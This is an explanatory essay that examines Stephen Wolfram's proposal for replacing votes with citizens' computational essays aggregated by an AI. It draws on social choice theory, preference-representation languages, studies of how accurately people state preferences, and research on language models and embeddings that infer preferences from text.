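# Computational essays as ballots: could an AI turn citizens' written preferences into collective decisions?

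## What Wolfram proposed and what a computational essay is

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who founded and runs the software company Wolfram Research, has suggested several times since 2018 that citizens could replace votes with computational essays. A computational essay is a document that mixes ordinary prose, code that states the author's meaning precisely, and the code's output. Each citizen would write one about how they want the world to be, and an AI would work out what policy to follow from millions of these essays. Wolfram presents the idea as a thought experiment.

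Wolfram's proposal changes both what citizens submit and how their preferences are combined. In existing elections, people pick one option out of a few, or rank several, and officials add up the totals to find the winner. A preference statement is anything a citizen submits to say what they want, whether a tick on a ballot or a ten-page computational essay, but the essay has room for far more. Instead of officials adding up votes, an AI system called an aggregator takes in all the preference statements and returns a decision or a collective text. The proposal therefore falls partly under social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one collective choice, and partly under the ethics of distribution and the theory of democracy.

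### The versions from 2018 to 2024

Wolfram had developed most of the ideas behind his proposal before he applied them to voting. In *Computational Law, Symbolic Discourse and the AI Constitution*, published in October 2016, he took up the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz's hope that law might become an exercise in computation. He wanted a formal language rich enough for contracts and statutes, and an "AI constitution", his term for the set of principles an AI follows when it makes decisions.

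Voters first appeared in Wolfram's proposal in May 2018, when he answered Byron Reese of the technology outlet Gigaom in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A* (Wolfram, 2018). He imagined a population as literate in a computer language as in a natural one. Each citizen would submit a program representing what they want to see happen, rather than choose A, B or C, and a machine would apply the AI constitution to millions of these programs. The machine would therefore have two separate inputs, the citizens' programs and a constitution whose principles do not come from them. Wolfram noted that these principles raise old questions of moral philosophy, such as whether to aim for higher average happiness or for a floor under the least happy. He regarded the idea "mostly as a thought experiment", given the practical issues.

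A year later, in May 2019, Wolfram replaced the program with an essay. In *A World Run with Code*, the edited transcript of a talk at a blockchain conference, he suggested in one sentence that everyone write a computational essay about what they want and that the essays go to "a big central AI". He conceded in the same sentence that this raises all the standard problems of political philosophy. Later that month, in *Mining the Computational Universe*, a conversation with other scientists and scholars on the website Edge, Wolfram (2019) put the number of essays at 100 million. He called this "a somewhat realistic view of what could happen" because a language able to describe the real world would let people express preferences in that much detail. The philosopher David Chalmers objected that theorems of social choice stand in the way and that morality in code would be a mess, and Wolfram agreed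 with the second objection.

Wolfram (2023) treats the idea most fully in "Governance in an AI World", a section of his March 2023 essay *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* He first asks why there must be collective decisions at all, if every person could have an AI with its own principles. His answer is that people share a physical environment, and that social cohesion requires some agreement in concepts. But he adds that even a rule about which side of the road to drive on might be unnecessary if cars had enough computing power to weave around one another. On this view, collective rules exist partly to keep the world simple enough for people to understand.

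He then assumes that humans are still in charge, so their preferences are what count, and that they remain separate individuals with minds of their own. He argues that earlier technology allowed little more than counting discrete votes. Now citizens could write computational essays, or talk with an AI that summarises their preferences, and another AI could use the results to work out "the best thing to do".

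In an April 2024 magazine interview, *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI* (Mangu-Ward, 2024), Wolfram described a version without code, which he called a "promptocracy". Everybody writes a little essay about how they want the world to be, and all the essays go into an AI. Whenever a decision comes up, someone asks the AI what to do in light of the essays. Whereas the 2018 programs went into an election, these essays form a standing store that the AI consults repeatedly, on questions their writers may never have considered. Wolfram was not sure how different this would be from existing government, which he described as already an attempt to build something like a machine out of people.

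The 2023 chapter on governance also appears in the ebook edition of *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (Wolfram, 2026).

### The parts of a computational essay

In *What Is a Computational Essay?*, Wolfram presents the computational essay as a form for teaching, homework and professional reports; he did not devise it for politics. He divides it into ordinary text, computer input and computer output. The text gives context and motivation. The input, usually a line or two of code, specifies exactly what the author is talking about, and the output gives the result, often as a chart.

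His first example is about the length of words. A sentence of prose introduces the question, one line of code fetches a list of common English words, and a second line counts the letters in each and draws a histogram. He then runs the same line for French, where the words tend to be longer. A reader who wonders about Russian can change one word in the code and run it again.

Wolfram's *Steps to Writing a Computational Essay*, a guide for authors, adds a fourth element, a one-sentence caption above each piece of code that explains what the code does. The guide limits each segment to one major point and each piece of code to three lines. Readers should be able to follow the logic from the text alone or from the outputs alone. This would be useful in a ballot, because a citizen who reads no code could still follow a neighbour's essay. But it doesn't settle which part prevails when prose and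 code disagree. For contracts, Wolfram said in 2016 that the formal version is the real one and the natural language is only a guide to it. He does not say whether the same would hold for voters.

Wolfram's examples of subjects for such essays include the battles of the English Civil War, the colours in van Gogh's paintings and the orbits of the planets. These are all matters of fact, whereas a voter has to state how things ought to be. The parts of a computational essay might still carry over to a ballot. In an invented example, a citizen writes that old people in her town should be able to get around without a car. Her code takes any bus timetable and computes the share of residents over 70 who live within 400 metres of a stop with a bus at least every 20 minutes during the day. The output is 58 percent for the present timetable and 81 percent for a plan before the council.

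The code defines what "able to get about" means in her statement. Anyone can also apply it to a timetable that did not exist when she wrote, which they could not do with a tick on a ballot. She may also find that the plan she meant to support scores worse than the one she opposed. Wolfram considers this kind of check a merit of the form for students, because when the results do not fit the story, either the code or the story is wrong.

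### Why code fixes meaning where prose does not

Wolfram made the case for code in the 2016 essay. He argued that words in a natural language get their meaning from the practice and experience of the people who use them. Lawyers write stylised English to narrow that meaning, but they cannot avoid relying on such words. A construct in a computer language, by contrast, has a defined effect on a computer that does not vary with the reader.

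Ordinary programming languages have this precision, but they mostly describe operations inside a computer, such as setting variables and calling functions. Wolfram therefore wants what he calls a computational language, a formal language that can also describe things in the world. He regards the Wolfram Language, his company's product, as the only full example, so he has a commercial interest in this part of the argument.

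The language is precise because its designers choose what each term means. The English word "plus" can refer to addition, a product name, a wire or an advantage, but the designers keep only addition. "New York City" becomes the legal entity with its legal borders. Typing "nyc" gives the same entity because the system converts it to the same internal form. Wolfram put the number of built-in functions at about 7,000 in 2023 and compared them to the words of a human language.

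A second advantage is that a reader puzzled by code can run it to see what it does, whereas a reader puzzled by an ordinary essay must, as Wolfram points out, eventually ask the author what they meant. This is convenient in a class of 30 students, but it would be close to necessary with 100 million authors, unless the aggregator could question each of them.

Wolfram acknowledged in 2016 that putting a statement into a formal language strips out its nuance and "poetry", and said he was after some meaning one can compute with, not the true meaning. At the time, the language could represent the banana in "you should eat a banana", but it had no meaningful way to represent "you", "should" or "eat". He was confident that careful design could supply all three. Still, political statements need "should" more than any other word, and the Edge version of the proposal depends on a language that can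 describe the real world well enough.

Code makes a statement's meaning precise, but that meaning may not be the one its author intended. Wolfram expected this problem with contracts. A program that translates English into formal language cannot determine what the writer meant, so it will offer several readings for a person to choose from. A precise statement also doesn't let anyone foresee all its consequences, because of what Wolfram calls computational irreducibility. For many processes, there is no quicker way to learn the outcome than to run them.

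### An essay in code, a conversation and an essay in plain language

Across these versions, Wolfram names three things a citizen might submit, apart from the bare program of 2018. The original form is the essay in code. The citizen must make her preferences precise herself before she submits it, and she can check the result if she can read the code.

The 2023 essay adds a conversation between the citizen and an AI that handles natural language, which can, in Wolfram's words, "draw out and debate" her preferences. The AI then summarises them in a feature vector, a list of numbers that each represent how strongly some feature is present. A vector such as (0.9, 0.2, −0.4) might record strong support for public transport, mild support for lower taxes and some opposition to new roads. Here the AI does the formalising, with the citizen present to correct it. But she may be unable to tell whether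 a list of several hundred numbers matches her preferences, and the AI may change those preferences by debating them before it records them. Wolfram does not say who would choose the features. If an official fixed the list beforehand, the vector would be more like a long questionnaire than an essay.

A citizen needs no training to write the plain-language essay of 2024. Large language models, AI systems that are trained on text and can read and write natural language and code, make this conceivable. The 2023 essay starts from ChatGPT, the best-known early product of this kind. By then, systems could process ordinary prose in a way they could not when Wolfram first spoke of voters submitting programs. But plain language lacks the precision for which he had wanted code. Wolfram wrote in 2023 that natural language gets one "a certain distance" in telling an AI what to do, and that attempts to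 be more exact soon turn into legalese. Under promptocracy, the aggregator must make a vague wish definite at the moment of decision, in the author's absence.

A citizen could also combine the forms by writing in prose, having a language model turn it into code, and approving or rejecting the translation. This would keep a readable formal statement without requiring everyone to program, but the citizen would need a way to tell a good translation from a bad one.

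### Preferences, utilities and the rule that combines them

Whatever form the statements take, some method has to turn them into one result, and a few terms from economics and social choice theory help describe that method. A preference is a person's ranking of one outcome above or equal to another. A utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is, either for a person's well-being or in that person's judgment. Well-being and judgment can differ. For example, a woman without children who cares about schools may judge a well-funded school to be very good, although it does nothing for her own well-being.

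An aggregation rule turns everyone's preferences into one collective result. Majority voting between two candidates is a simple example. A social welfare function is an aggregation rule that ranks outcomes for society as a whole. When everyone's utility is given as a number, it is a formula applied to those numbers, such as their sum or average.

The choice of formula can determine which policy is chosen. Wolfram illustrated this in 2016 by supposing that AIs could shape the distribution of happiness among people. Somebody would then have to say whether to maximise its mean, median, mode or some quantile (the level that a given share of people fall below). The invented numbers below show the well-being of five people under three policies.

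| Policy | Well-being of the five people | Mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 5, 10, 10 | 6.0 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2, 2, 7, 7, 7 | 5.0 | 7 | 2 |
| C | 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4.4 | 4 | 4 |

Policy A has the highest mean, B the highest median and C the highest minimum. Even an aggregator that knew all fifteen numbers exactly would have no reason to prefer one of these measures. Longer and more exact essays might improve the numbers, but the aggregator would still have to choose a measure.

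### Wolfram's verdict

Wolfram reached much the same conclusion in 2023, writing that AI can "tune up" democracy but does not seem to deliver "any fundamentally new solution for making collective decisions". In an ordinary vote, A wins if 60 percent choose it and 40 percent choose B. Essays give a more detailed picture, but the AI still cannot make everyone happy all the time. It needs base principles for when it can't, such as when a policy is very good for 99 percent of people and very bad for the rest. Wolfram holds that no theory supplies the right principles, so humans have to choose them and write them into an AI constitution. They would write it mostly in computational language, with examples for distinctions that are hard to define exactly. Different groups will want different constitutions.

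He also points out that an AI that knows everyone's detailed preferences could readjust collective decisions continually, and people would lose track of what was going on. He proposes that the AI weigh consistency among other things. That is sensible enough, but somebody must decide how much weight to give it, so the constitution would need another principle.

People would still have to choose a rule for turning essays into decisions, and no rule is uniquely correct. This is not a special defect of essays, since existing elections also run on rules that somebody chose and nobody has proved right. Essays might still produce better decisions than ballots do under whatever rule people choose, and any gain would have to come from that. But Wolfram doesn't describe in any of the versions how the AI would get from the essays to a policy, or how anyone would check that it had done so properly.

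### The argument in five premises

Wolfram does not set the idea out as a formal argument. The following reconstructs what someone would have to believe to conclude that an aggregator working from citizens' statements could replace a vote.

1. Votes among a few options discard information that matters. A vote for a party carries no trace of which of its policies the voter wanted, or how badly. If that information made no difference to good decisions, there would be little point in collecting it.

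2. Citizens can and will state truthfully what they want. The first half concerns ability: the version of 2018 presupposes a public fluent in a computer language, and every version presupposes people who know their own minds. The second half concerns honesty, since someone who knows that an AI will act on her essay may gain by exaggerating.

3. An AI can read the statements faithfully and extend them to new options. The promptocracy of 2024 depends on this premise most heavily, because there the AI answers questions that the essays may not mention.

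4. There is a defensible rule for combining them. Wolfram denies that there is a uniquely right one. The premise requires less, namely a rule that its supporters could justify to the people who lose by it.

5. A decision reached in this way may bind everyone. That includes citizens whose essays asked for the opposite, and those who never wrote one.

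## What a citizen can say in a formal preference statement

*AI and Lossy Bottlenecks* (2023), by Bruce Schneier, a writer on technology and public policy, and Tantum Collins, an AI researcher, gives a short version of the first premise, that votes discard information that matters. "Lossy" is a term from information theory for a channel that loses part of the message. Schneier and Collins use the example of a restaurant menu. Diners' wishes vary widely and so does what a kitchen could cook, but there is no practical way to connect the two, so people choose from a few dozen dishes. Voters likewise hold nuanced positions on many issues but must pick one of two to five candidates or parties. Schneier and Collins imagine an AI that knows each voter's views in detail and argues for policies on her behalf.

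A vote among four parties carries at most two bits of information, because two yes/no answers are enough to single out one of four. Recording a voter's positions on twenty yes/no issues takes twenty bits, and recording how much each issue matters to her takes more. In *Democracy on Mars 3*, an essay on how settlers on Mars might design a democracy from scratch, Collins notes that ballots also don't record a voter's reasons, how long she has held her view, or what she would give up to get her way.

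Lost information matters only if it could change the decision, and sometimes it could. Suppose five voters choose between parties X and Y, which disagree on three issues. Three voters side with X on two issues each, a different pair for each voter, and they vote for X. The other two side with Y on everything. X wins by three votes to two, although three of the five voters agree with Y on each issue. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. Statements about issues would reveal the conflict, which is enough to support the first premise for some elections. But votes also don't show which issues matter most to each voter, and Y's programme might still be the worse choice if the three X voters care most about the issues on which they agree with X.

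Some of the loss may also be useful. A reader who commented on Schneier and Collins's essay pointed out that menus keep kitchens manageable. Similarly, parties put together programmes that one government can carry out. Schneier and Collins themselves worry about privacy, consider human deliberation crucial, and call the whole idea science fiction for now.

### Languages for a million packages

Twenty yes/no issues can be combined into 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 packages. Looking at each one for a second would take a citizen twelve days without a break. Ranking them all by comparing two at a time would take at least 19 million comparisons, or about six years at ten seconds each. Any statement about packages therefore has to be much shorter than a list of them. Economists and computer scientists have designed several formal languages for this, each of which is compact for some preferences but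 impractical for others.

The simplest formal preference statement is a ranking of a few named options. A citizen can rank five budgets in any of 120 orders, and processing the rankings takes almost no computation. But a ranking doesn't record how strongly a citizen prefers one option to another. Someone who barely prefers her first choice to her second submits the same ranking as someone who finds the second intolerable. A ranking also doesn't cover options that weren't listed, such as a sixth budget.

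Weighted goals let a citizen show how strongly she wants or dislikes each thing by giving it a number, such as 30 for a swimming pool, 20 for a library and −40 for a tax rise. The score of a package is the sum of the numbers for the things in it, so the pool and library together score 50 without the tax rise and 10 with it. Twenty issues need only twenty numbers, but the sum treats the goals as independent. A citizen who thinks a pool makes a sports hall less useful needs a further number for that pair. Twenty issues have 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of all sizes. Scoring a package is quick, but finding the best one within a spending limit is a version of the knapsack problem, for which no known method is fast in every large case.

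People's preferences often depend on circumstances, and many people would struggle to give numbers for them. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) uses the example of someone who wants red wine with meat and white wine with fish, all else equal. "All else equal" means that the preference holds whatever the other features are, as long as both outcomes share them. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) describes a language made of such statements, along with a diagram of which features depend on which.

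In a town, a citizen might write that she prefers a tram to more buses. If the town builds the tram, she wants the high street closed to cars, and otherwise she wants it open. These lines rank all four packages:

1. tram, street closed
2. tram, street open
3. buses, street open
4. buses, street closed

They also commit her, perhaps without her noticing, to ranking the tram with the wrong street plan above the buses with the right one. This gives the tram priority over the street plan, though she never wrote that it matters more.

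Conditional preferences don't express how much a citizen wants each thing, so they are weak where budgets are tight. Suppose a citizen prefers a pool to no pool and a library to no library, all else equal. If the town can afford only one, these preferences don't settle which she would rather have, because the two outcomes differ in both features. Statements also grow quickly when one feature depends on many others, since a wish that depends on five yes/no features may need 32 lines. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) reports that when no feature depends on itself through a chain of others, a computer can find the best outcome in time proportional to the size of the statement. Even then, deciding whether one given outcome beats another can be intractable, and a council would often want to compare two given proposals.

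Bidding languages come from auctions in which people want bundles of goods. Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, use one called XOR bids. The bidder lists some bundles, each with a value, and any other bundle is worth as much as the most valuable listed bundle inside it:

v(b) = max { v(b′) : b′ is on the list and b′ ⊆ b }

A citizen who wants a clinic at any one of ten sites, and gains nothing from a second clinic, can write an XOR bid with ten lines of 30 points each. In weighted goals, the nearest equivalent is a penalty on every pair of sites, which takes 45 extra numbers. But if she wants twenty unrelated projects, every bundle is worth more than any smaller bundle within it, so her XOR bid needs 1,048,575 lines where weighted goals need twenty. XOR bids also assume that nobody is worse off with more goods, because a bidder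 can throw away what she does not want. A resident can't throw away a waste incinerator, so she would have to list its absence as a good. Combining many people's bids is another optimisation problem that can be hard in the worst case.

A computational essay can contain any of these languages, since a program can compute whatever score its author specifies. But an aggregator that can only run the essay and read the score has to try every package to be certain of finding the best. With twenty issues, this takes about a million runs per citizen, which is feasible, but with sixty it takes more than a billion billion.

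### An essay on a town budget

The following invented essay is about a town's annual budget. Its author works late shifts at the hospital, and she begins in prose:

> I need a bus home after ten at night. The town also owes its old people a way to get around without a car. Youth workers keep teenagers busy, and that means fewer burglaries. The women's shelter must keep its money whatever else happens, and the town must not spend more than it takes in. Sunday should be a day of rest, so the swimming pool should be shut that day.

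Her code scores any budget that anyone might propose. Amounts of money are in millions of dollars.

```
score(budget):
    if budget.spending > budget.income: reject
    if budget.shelter < 1: reject

    points = 4 * late buses per night on my route
    points = points + 0.5 * percent of over-70s near a frequent bus
    burglaries_prevented = 40 * budget.youth_work
    points = points + 0.5 * burglaries_prevented
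    if pool opens on Sunday: points = points - 10
    return points
```

Two budgets are before the council. Both balance and both give the shelter at least $1 million, so neither is rejected.

| | Budget A | Points | Budget B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late buses on her route | 6 a night | 24 | 2 a night | 8 |
| Over-70s near a frequent bus | 60% | 30 | 64% | 32 |
| Youth work | $0.5 million | 10 | $1 million | 20 |
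| Pool on Sundays | open | −10 | shut | 0 |
| Total | | 54 | | 60 |

Budget B wins, although it would leave her with four fewer buses home. She might be content with that or change a weight.

The lines of code look alike, but they express different kinds of preference. She wants more buses on her route out of self-interest. In the line about the over-70s, she expresses a view of the common good, which she would presumably defend to people who gain nothing from it. The two lines that reject a budget are hard limits rather than large weights, so no number of extra buses can compensate for closing the shelter.

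The figure of 40 burglaries per million dollars is a factual belief that may be wrong. If the true number is below 16, Budget A is better by her own values. An aggregator could keep her wish for fewer burglaries but use a better estimate of what youth work achieves. The author of a LessWrong post, *LLMs may enable direct democracy at scale*, made a similar suggestion in the discussion below it, proposing to separate the complaint "My cost of living is too high" from the claim that taxes must therefore fall. Code makes this easier if the citizen has put the belief on its own line. She may not have, since Collins observes that moral and factual considerations are tangled together in people's minds. A citizen who writes only that youth work is worth 20 points per million has merged the two, and nobody can tell from the number what evidence would change her mind.

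The Sunday line is a wish about how other people live. She doesn't swim, and she loses nothing when the pool is open. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are about the goods and opportunities one should have oneself, from external preferences like this one, which are about those other people should have. He argued that counting external preferences fails to treat people as equals, because how much one person gets then depends partly on how others regard that person or their way of life. The Sunday line decides the outcome in this essay, since Budget A wins by 64 points to 60 without it.

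Deleting every such line before counting would also remove the line about old people, which on Dworkin's definition is a preference about what others should have, unless the citizen offers it as a claim about what the town owes them. Dworkin saw that benevolent wishes can cause double counting as well as hostile ones. If non-swimmers ask for a pool because they admire athletes, the swimmers' interests count once through their own preferences and again through their admirers'. The code doesn't distinguish the two lines, so someone would have to decide which reasons are admissible and ask citizens to label their wishes accordingly. An ordinary vote contains the same mixture, but officials can't see it and so don't have to sort it.

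### How accurately people state what they want

All this assumes that the weights are right. The best test of that assumption is *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?* (Budish and Kessler, 2016), which studied 132 Wharton MBA students choosing among 25 real course sections for their next semester. The students used a form of weighted goals. They gave each course a value from 1 to 100 and could add or subtract points for any pair of courses taken together. They had ten minutes, and an on-screen tool showed them the ten schedules that currently scored highest.

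To find out what the students really wanted, the researchers then showed each student up to 19 pairs of complete schedules and asked which she preferred, and how strongly. They treated these direct choices as the truth and checked whether the formal statement implied the same choices.

The students' numbers matched their choices between schedules in 84 percent of 1,661 comparisons, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Three quarters of the students had at least one contradiction between their numbers and their choices. Errors were more common when preferences were weak. Students' statements were wrong in 8 percent of cases when they strongly preferred one schedule and, by the study's counts, in about a third when they preferred it only slightly.

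Budish and Kessler also found that contradictions were 21 percentage points more likely when the comparison between two schedules depended on the exact numbers a student had entered than when the student's ranking of individual courses was enough to settle it. Students were evidently much better at ranking courses than at assigning them exact values. The typical student used no pair adjustments, and some had wishes that the language could not express, such as having classes spread over the week. Wharton's staff had considered letting students adjust the value of larger sets of courses, which would have covered every possible preference, but decided that it would be too complicated.

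The mistakes affected who was better off. The statements went into a new allocation method, which gives students nearly equal budgets of points, finds prices at which the supply of seats roughly meets demand, and buys each student the best schedule her budget allows. Every student also took part in Wharton's existing auction. If the statements had been accurate, 79 students would have been better off under the new method and 35 under the auction. Judged by students' direct choices between schedules, 56 were better off under the new method and 42 under the auction. Of the other 34, half received the same schedule from both and half showed no consistent preference. The new method's lead in this comparison fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the method also produced less envy of other students' schedules. Wharton adopted it in 2013 with more training on how to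 express strength of preference, and the share of students satisfied with their schedules rose from 45 to 64 percent.

This cautiously supports the second premise, since imperfect statements can still improve on a cruder method. The students were probably less careful because they had only ten minutes and no real stakes. But they were choosing for themselves among courses they could imagine taking, and few citizens can imagine a sewerage programme as vividly. The weakness in measuring strength of preference is also a problem for computational essays, because strength is much of what they add to a ranking. In the invented essay, Budget B leads by 10 percent of its own score, which is less than the typical lead of about 13 percent when the Wharton statements picked the wrong schedule.

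### Preferences that form under questioning

A more radical objection is that on many questions people have no prior preference to report. In experiments from the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets of similar average value, one with a high chance of a small prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but asked for more money to sell the riskier one. Choosing drew their attention to the chance of winning, while pricing drew it to the size of the prize. Later work by them and others concluded more generally that people often construct a preference while they answer, and that the form of the question helps determine the result.

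If this holds for budgets, a citizen could write one essay when asked how many points a late bus is worth and a different one when asked how many late buses she would give up to keep the pool shut on Sundays. Neither essay would misreport her preference, because she would have no settled preference on the matter.

The Wharton data suggest that the objection applies more to slight preferences than to strong ones. When people went from giving numbers to choosing directly, their strong preferences held nine times out of ten, while their slight ones often did not. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, describe a similar pattern in older research on human choice. People do sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but mostly among options they value about equally, and gross violations are rare once researchers allow for random error.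 A citizen who wants to save the shelter probably wanted to before anyone asked, but she may not have valued each burglary prevented at 0.5 points until she had to give a number.

Forming a view while writing need not be a fault, either. Collins imagines an AI adviser that shows a voter the tension between, say, lower taxes and better schools, and helps her adjust her principles and particular judgements until they fit. Patients do something similar with doctors when the treatment they want does not exist. But Collins also asks when helping someone face a contradiction becomes persuading her, and he has no clear test. Whoever designs the questions would have some influence over the answers, and if millions of citizens used the same adviser, a small push in one direction could change the overall result.

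### Who can write one, and who can check it

Most adults cannot write even the short program above. An ordinary ballot takes everyone about the same effort, whereas an essay favors people with more education and spare time. Even among Wharton students, those with above-average grades had an error rate about 4 percentage points lower, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Collins notes that petitions and legal action already attract the privileged. Ballots that required code would presumably be worse. The LessWrong proposal would give every written ballot equal and capped influence. That prevents long essays from counting for more than short ones, but it doesn't help a citizen whose essay fails to express what she meant.

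Large language models now write code from ordinary speech, so a citizen might only need to talk. Research on bundles gives this some support. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied the course problem and let students add a paragraph of plain text, such as a wish to have classes close together or to avoid two courses on similar topics. A model used the paragraph to answer comparisons between schedules, and those answers were used to correct the student's original numbers. This raised the value of the resulting schedules by 19 percent, compared with 14 percent when students answered twenty such comparisons themselves. Huang and colleagues report that their best model-based assistant, which could open with a question in plain language, needed up to five times fewer questions than an older method to reach a nearly optimal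 division of goods.

Both studies simulated their participants. Soumalias and colleagues had a language model write the paragraphs from a complete set of numerical values, so every simulated student had exact preferences. They calibrated the errors in the original numbers to Budish and Kessler's findings, but did not calibrate the paragraphs this way. The results from Soumalias and colleagues and from Huang and colleagues show that models can recover preferences from prose when the preferences are already definite. The harder problem of handling preferences that are not yet definite remains open.

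The numbers that models supply may also be unreliable. Ford and colleagues gave six models short descriptions of what a traveller or tenant wanted and asked for prices in two ways. They asked for the most the person would pay for a single flight, apartment or hotel room, and for how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another. If a person's wishes fit a single scale of money, the two methods should agree. In all nine sets of questions, five of the models gave answers that fit no single scale, and the sixth did so in four sets. The errors averaged between 2 and 6 percent of the price for flights and apartments but 19 to 45 percent for hotels. In 2 to 12 percent of comparisons, depending on the model, the two methods clearly favoured opposite offers. This resembles the reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic found, although Ford and colleagues tested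 no people and so cannot tell whether models are less consistent than the humans they would write for. A citizen who dictates her essay could therefore get a different program depending on how the model chose the weights.

A citizen therefore has to be able to check her formal statement, and one method is to translate it back into plain language. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) tested a version of this on about 900 people, half of whom judged moral dilemmas and half of whom chose films. After each choice, some of them saw sentences describing what the system had inferred about them, such as that they loved emotional depth, and could correct these. On moral dilemmas, the corrections made the system's predictions of their other choices 2 to 5 percentage points more accurate. On films, rating each inference on a five-point scale improved accuracy by about 3 points.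 Simply keeping or removing inferences didn't improve it, yet people clearly preferred the resulting summaries. A citizen's approval of a readable summary is therefore weak evidence that the formal statement behind it is right.

A second method is to check what the essay does, as the Wharton students could with their list of top ten schedules. A citizen who can't read code can still say which of two budgets she prefers, and the computer can compare her answers with the essay's scores. If the essay is wrong about 16 percent of pairs, as the Wharton statements were, twenty randomly chosen pairs will reveal at least one error 97 percent of the time. But if the model left out the line about the shelter, and this affects only one pair of budgets in a hundred, twenty pairs will miss the mistake four times out of five. Ordinary budgets may never approach the limits a citizen cares about most, so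 random testing will tend to miss errors in them, and the test would have to deliberately include budgets that cut the shelter.

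## How an AI reads a statement and answers for its author

The third premise is that an AI can read citizens' statements faithfully and extend them to options their authors never considered. The AI must do three things: run the code in a statement, interpret the prose, and predict what the author would say about a proposal she did not mention. It could be good at one of these and bad at another.

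An AI answering for the hospital worker has to execute the code in her essay on the town budget, interpret the prose, and predict her views on matters the essay doesn't cover. Suppose the council drafts a new budget that cuts some daytime buses and pays for a minibus to collect old people from their doors. Executing her code takes no judgement. It awards half a point for each percent of over-70s who live near a frequent bus. The minibus doesn't count because it has no stops, so the new budget loses points. But she also wrote in prose that the town owes its old people a way to get around without a car, which the minibus would provide. An aggregator that interprets the prose would therefore score the budget higher than one that runs the code. If the budget also sells the town's art collection, about which she wrote nothing, the aggregator can only predict her view from data about her and people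 like her.

The tasks differ in how people can check them. Anyone can rerun a program and get the same score, and people can dispute an interpretation by pointing to the words. But only the author can confirm a prediction of her answer, and the AI makes the prediction so that nobody has to ask her.

### Two readings of one sentence

Suppose another citizen writes "Protect small shops". His town has 40 small shops and an empty department store. The council can afford to subsidise the rents of the existing shops or to convert the store into 20 cheap units for new ones. These are invented forecasts for five years' time:

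| | Rent subsidy | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Present shops still open | 38 | 30 |
| New small shops | 0 | 20 |
| Small shops in total | 38 | 50 |

If he wants to save the livelihoods of shopkeepers he knows, the subsidy is better, because the new units would put eight more of them out of business. If he wants a town centre of small shops rather than chains, the conversion is better. He may want neither, and instead want more police patrols after a series of burglaries.

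Code could express either of the first two wishes exactly, but it can't show which one he meant. A language model has to infer that from the context. If it infers the same meaning for everyone who used the phrase, it may misread thousands of statements in the same direction. Asking the author would settle the question in seconds, but promptocracy doesn't include that step.

### From words and choices to a prediction

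The simplest way to predict someone's preferences is to infer weighted goals from her choices instead of asking her for the numbers. She chooses between pairs of options, each described by a few features such as its cost and the number of people it serves, and a program finds the weights that best account for her choices. In the Thurstone-Mosteller model, a standard statistical model of choice, her liking for each option x varies randomly around its score μ(x), so that

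P(she prefers a to b) = Φ(μ(a) − μ(b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a gap of 0.7 gives 76 percent and a gap of 2 gives 98 percent. The result therefore includes a measure of its own uncertainty. But this method ignores any feature that is not on the list.

A large language model can instead work from text, so nobody has to fix a list of features in advance. Its operators can prompt it with a person's statement, a description of her and some of her past choices, then ask which of two new proposals she would prefer. They can also fine-tune it, adjusting its internal parameters using many examples of people's choices.

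A third method uses an embedding, which turns each text into a long list of numbers that serve as coordinates. An aggregator could embed a citizen's essay and every proposal, then treat the distance between the essay and a proposal as the citizen's disagreement with it. Calculating distances takes little compute, so this would be convenient with millions of essays, but it only works if texts that are close together express compatible views.

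### Similar wording and opposite opinions

The similarity between two texts' embeddings usually reflects only loosely whether the texts agree, according to Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*. Developers train embedding models mainly for tasks such as search, where two texts on the same topic should be close together whether or not they agree. In one example, a text argues that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics. A copy altered to argue the opposite had a similarity of 0.87 to the original, where 1 is the maximum. A text that expressed the original opinion in different words had a similarity of only 0.82.

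Blair and colleagues explain this by splitting similarity into two parts, one from stance and values and the other from wording and style. The usual measure adds the two with equal weight. This fault is hard to notice in ordinary debates, because people who agree often use the same words, so wording helps to predict agreement.

Researchers tested embedding models on 11 data sets from online deliberations with 1,462 participants. Each test used a participant's own text and two statements, one of which she had rated higher. A model passed if it placed the preferred statement closer to her text. The best existing model passed 65.2 percent of the tests, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers then had a language model rewrite participants' texts to produce 875 harder tests, in which one statement expressed the same opinion in different words and the other kept the words but reversed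 the opinion. The same embedding model passed 48.3 percent of these. Another widely used model passed only 6.3 percent, meaning it nearly always placed the reversed opinion closer to the participant's text.

Blair and colleagues then generated similar examples on 2,000 political and social issues and trained the best model further on them to make it rely less on shared wording. Its accuracy rose to 80.0 percent on the hard tests but only to 68.6 percent on the real data. Accuracy fell on three of the 11 real data sets, including a discussion of universal basic income, where it dropped from 69.2 to 61.9 percent.

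Participants' votes on the topic helped more than the general training did. When the researchers used those votes to find the 20 directions in the embedding space that mattered most for each topic, accuracy on the real data reached 77.6 percent. About 50 comparisons on a topic were enough to outperform the general training. This suggests that Wolfram's proposal would work better if citizens also answered a few direct questions about the decision instead of only writing an essay. Blair and colleagues recommend using such embeddings to make sense of a debate, but advise against basing binding decisions on them.

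### Predicting choices in Brazil

The most direct test of predicting citizens' views on political programmes comes from work on augmented democracy, which the researcher César Hidalgo proposed in 2018. Each citizen would have a software agent, or "digital twin", that represents her views on individual policies, so she would not have to accept a party's whole programme.

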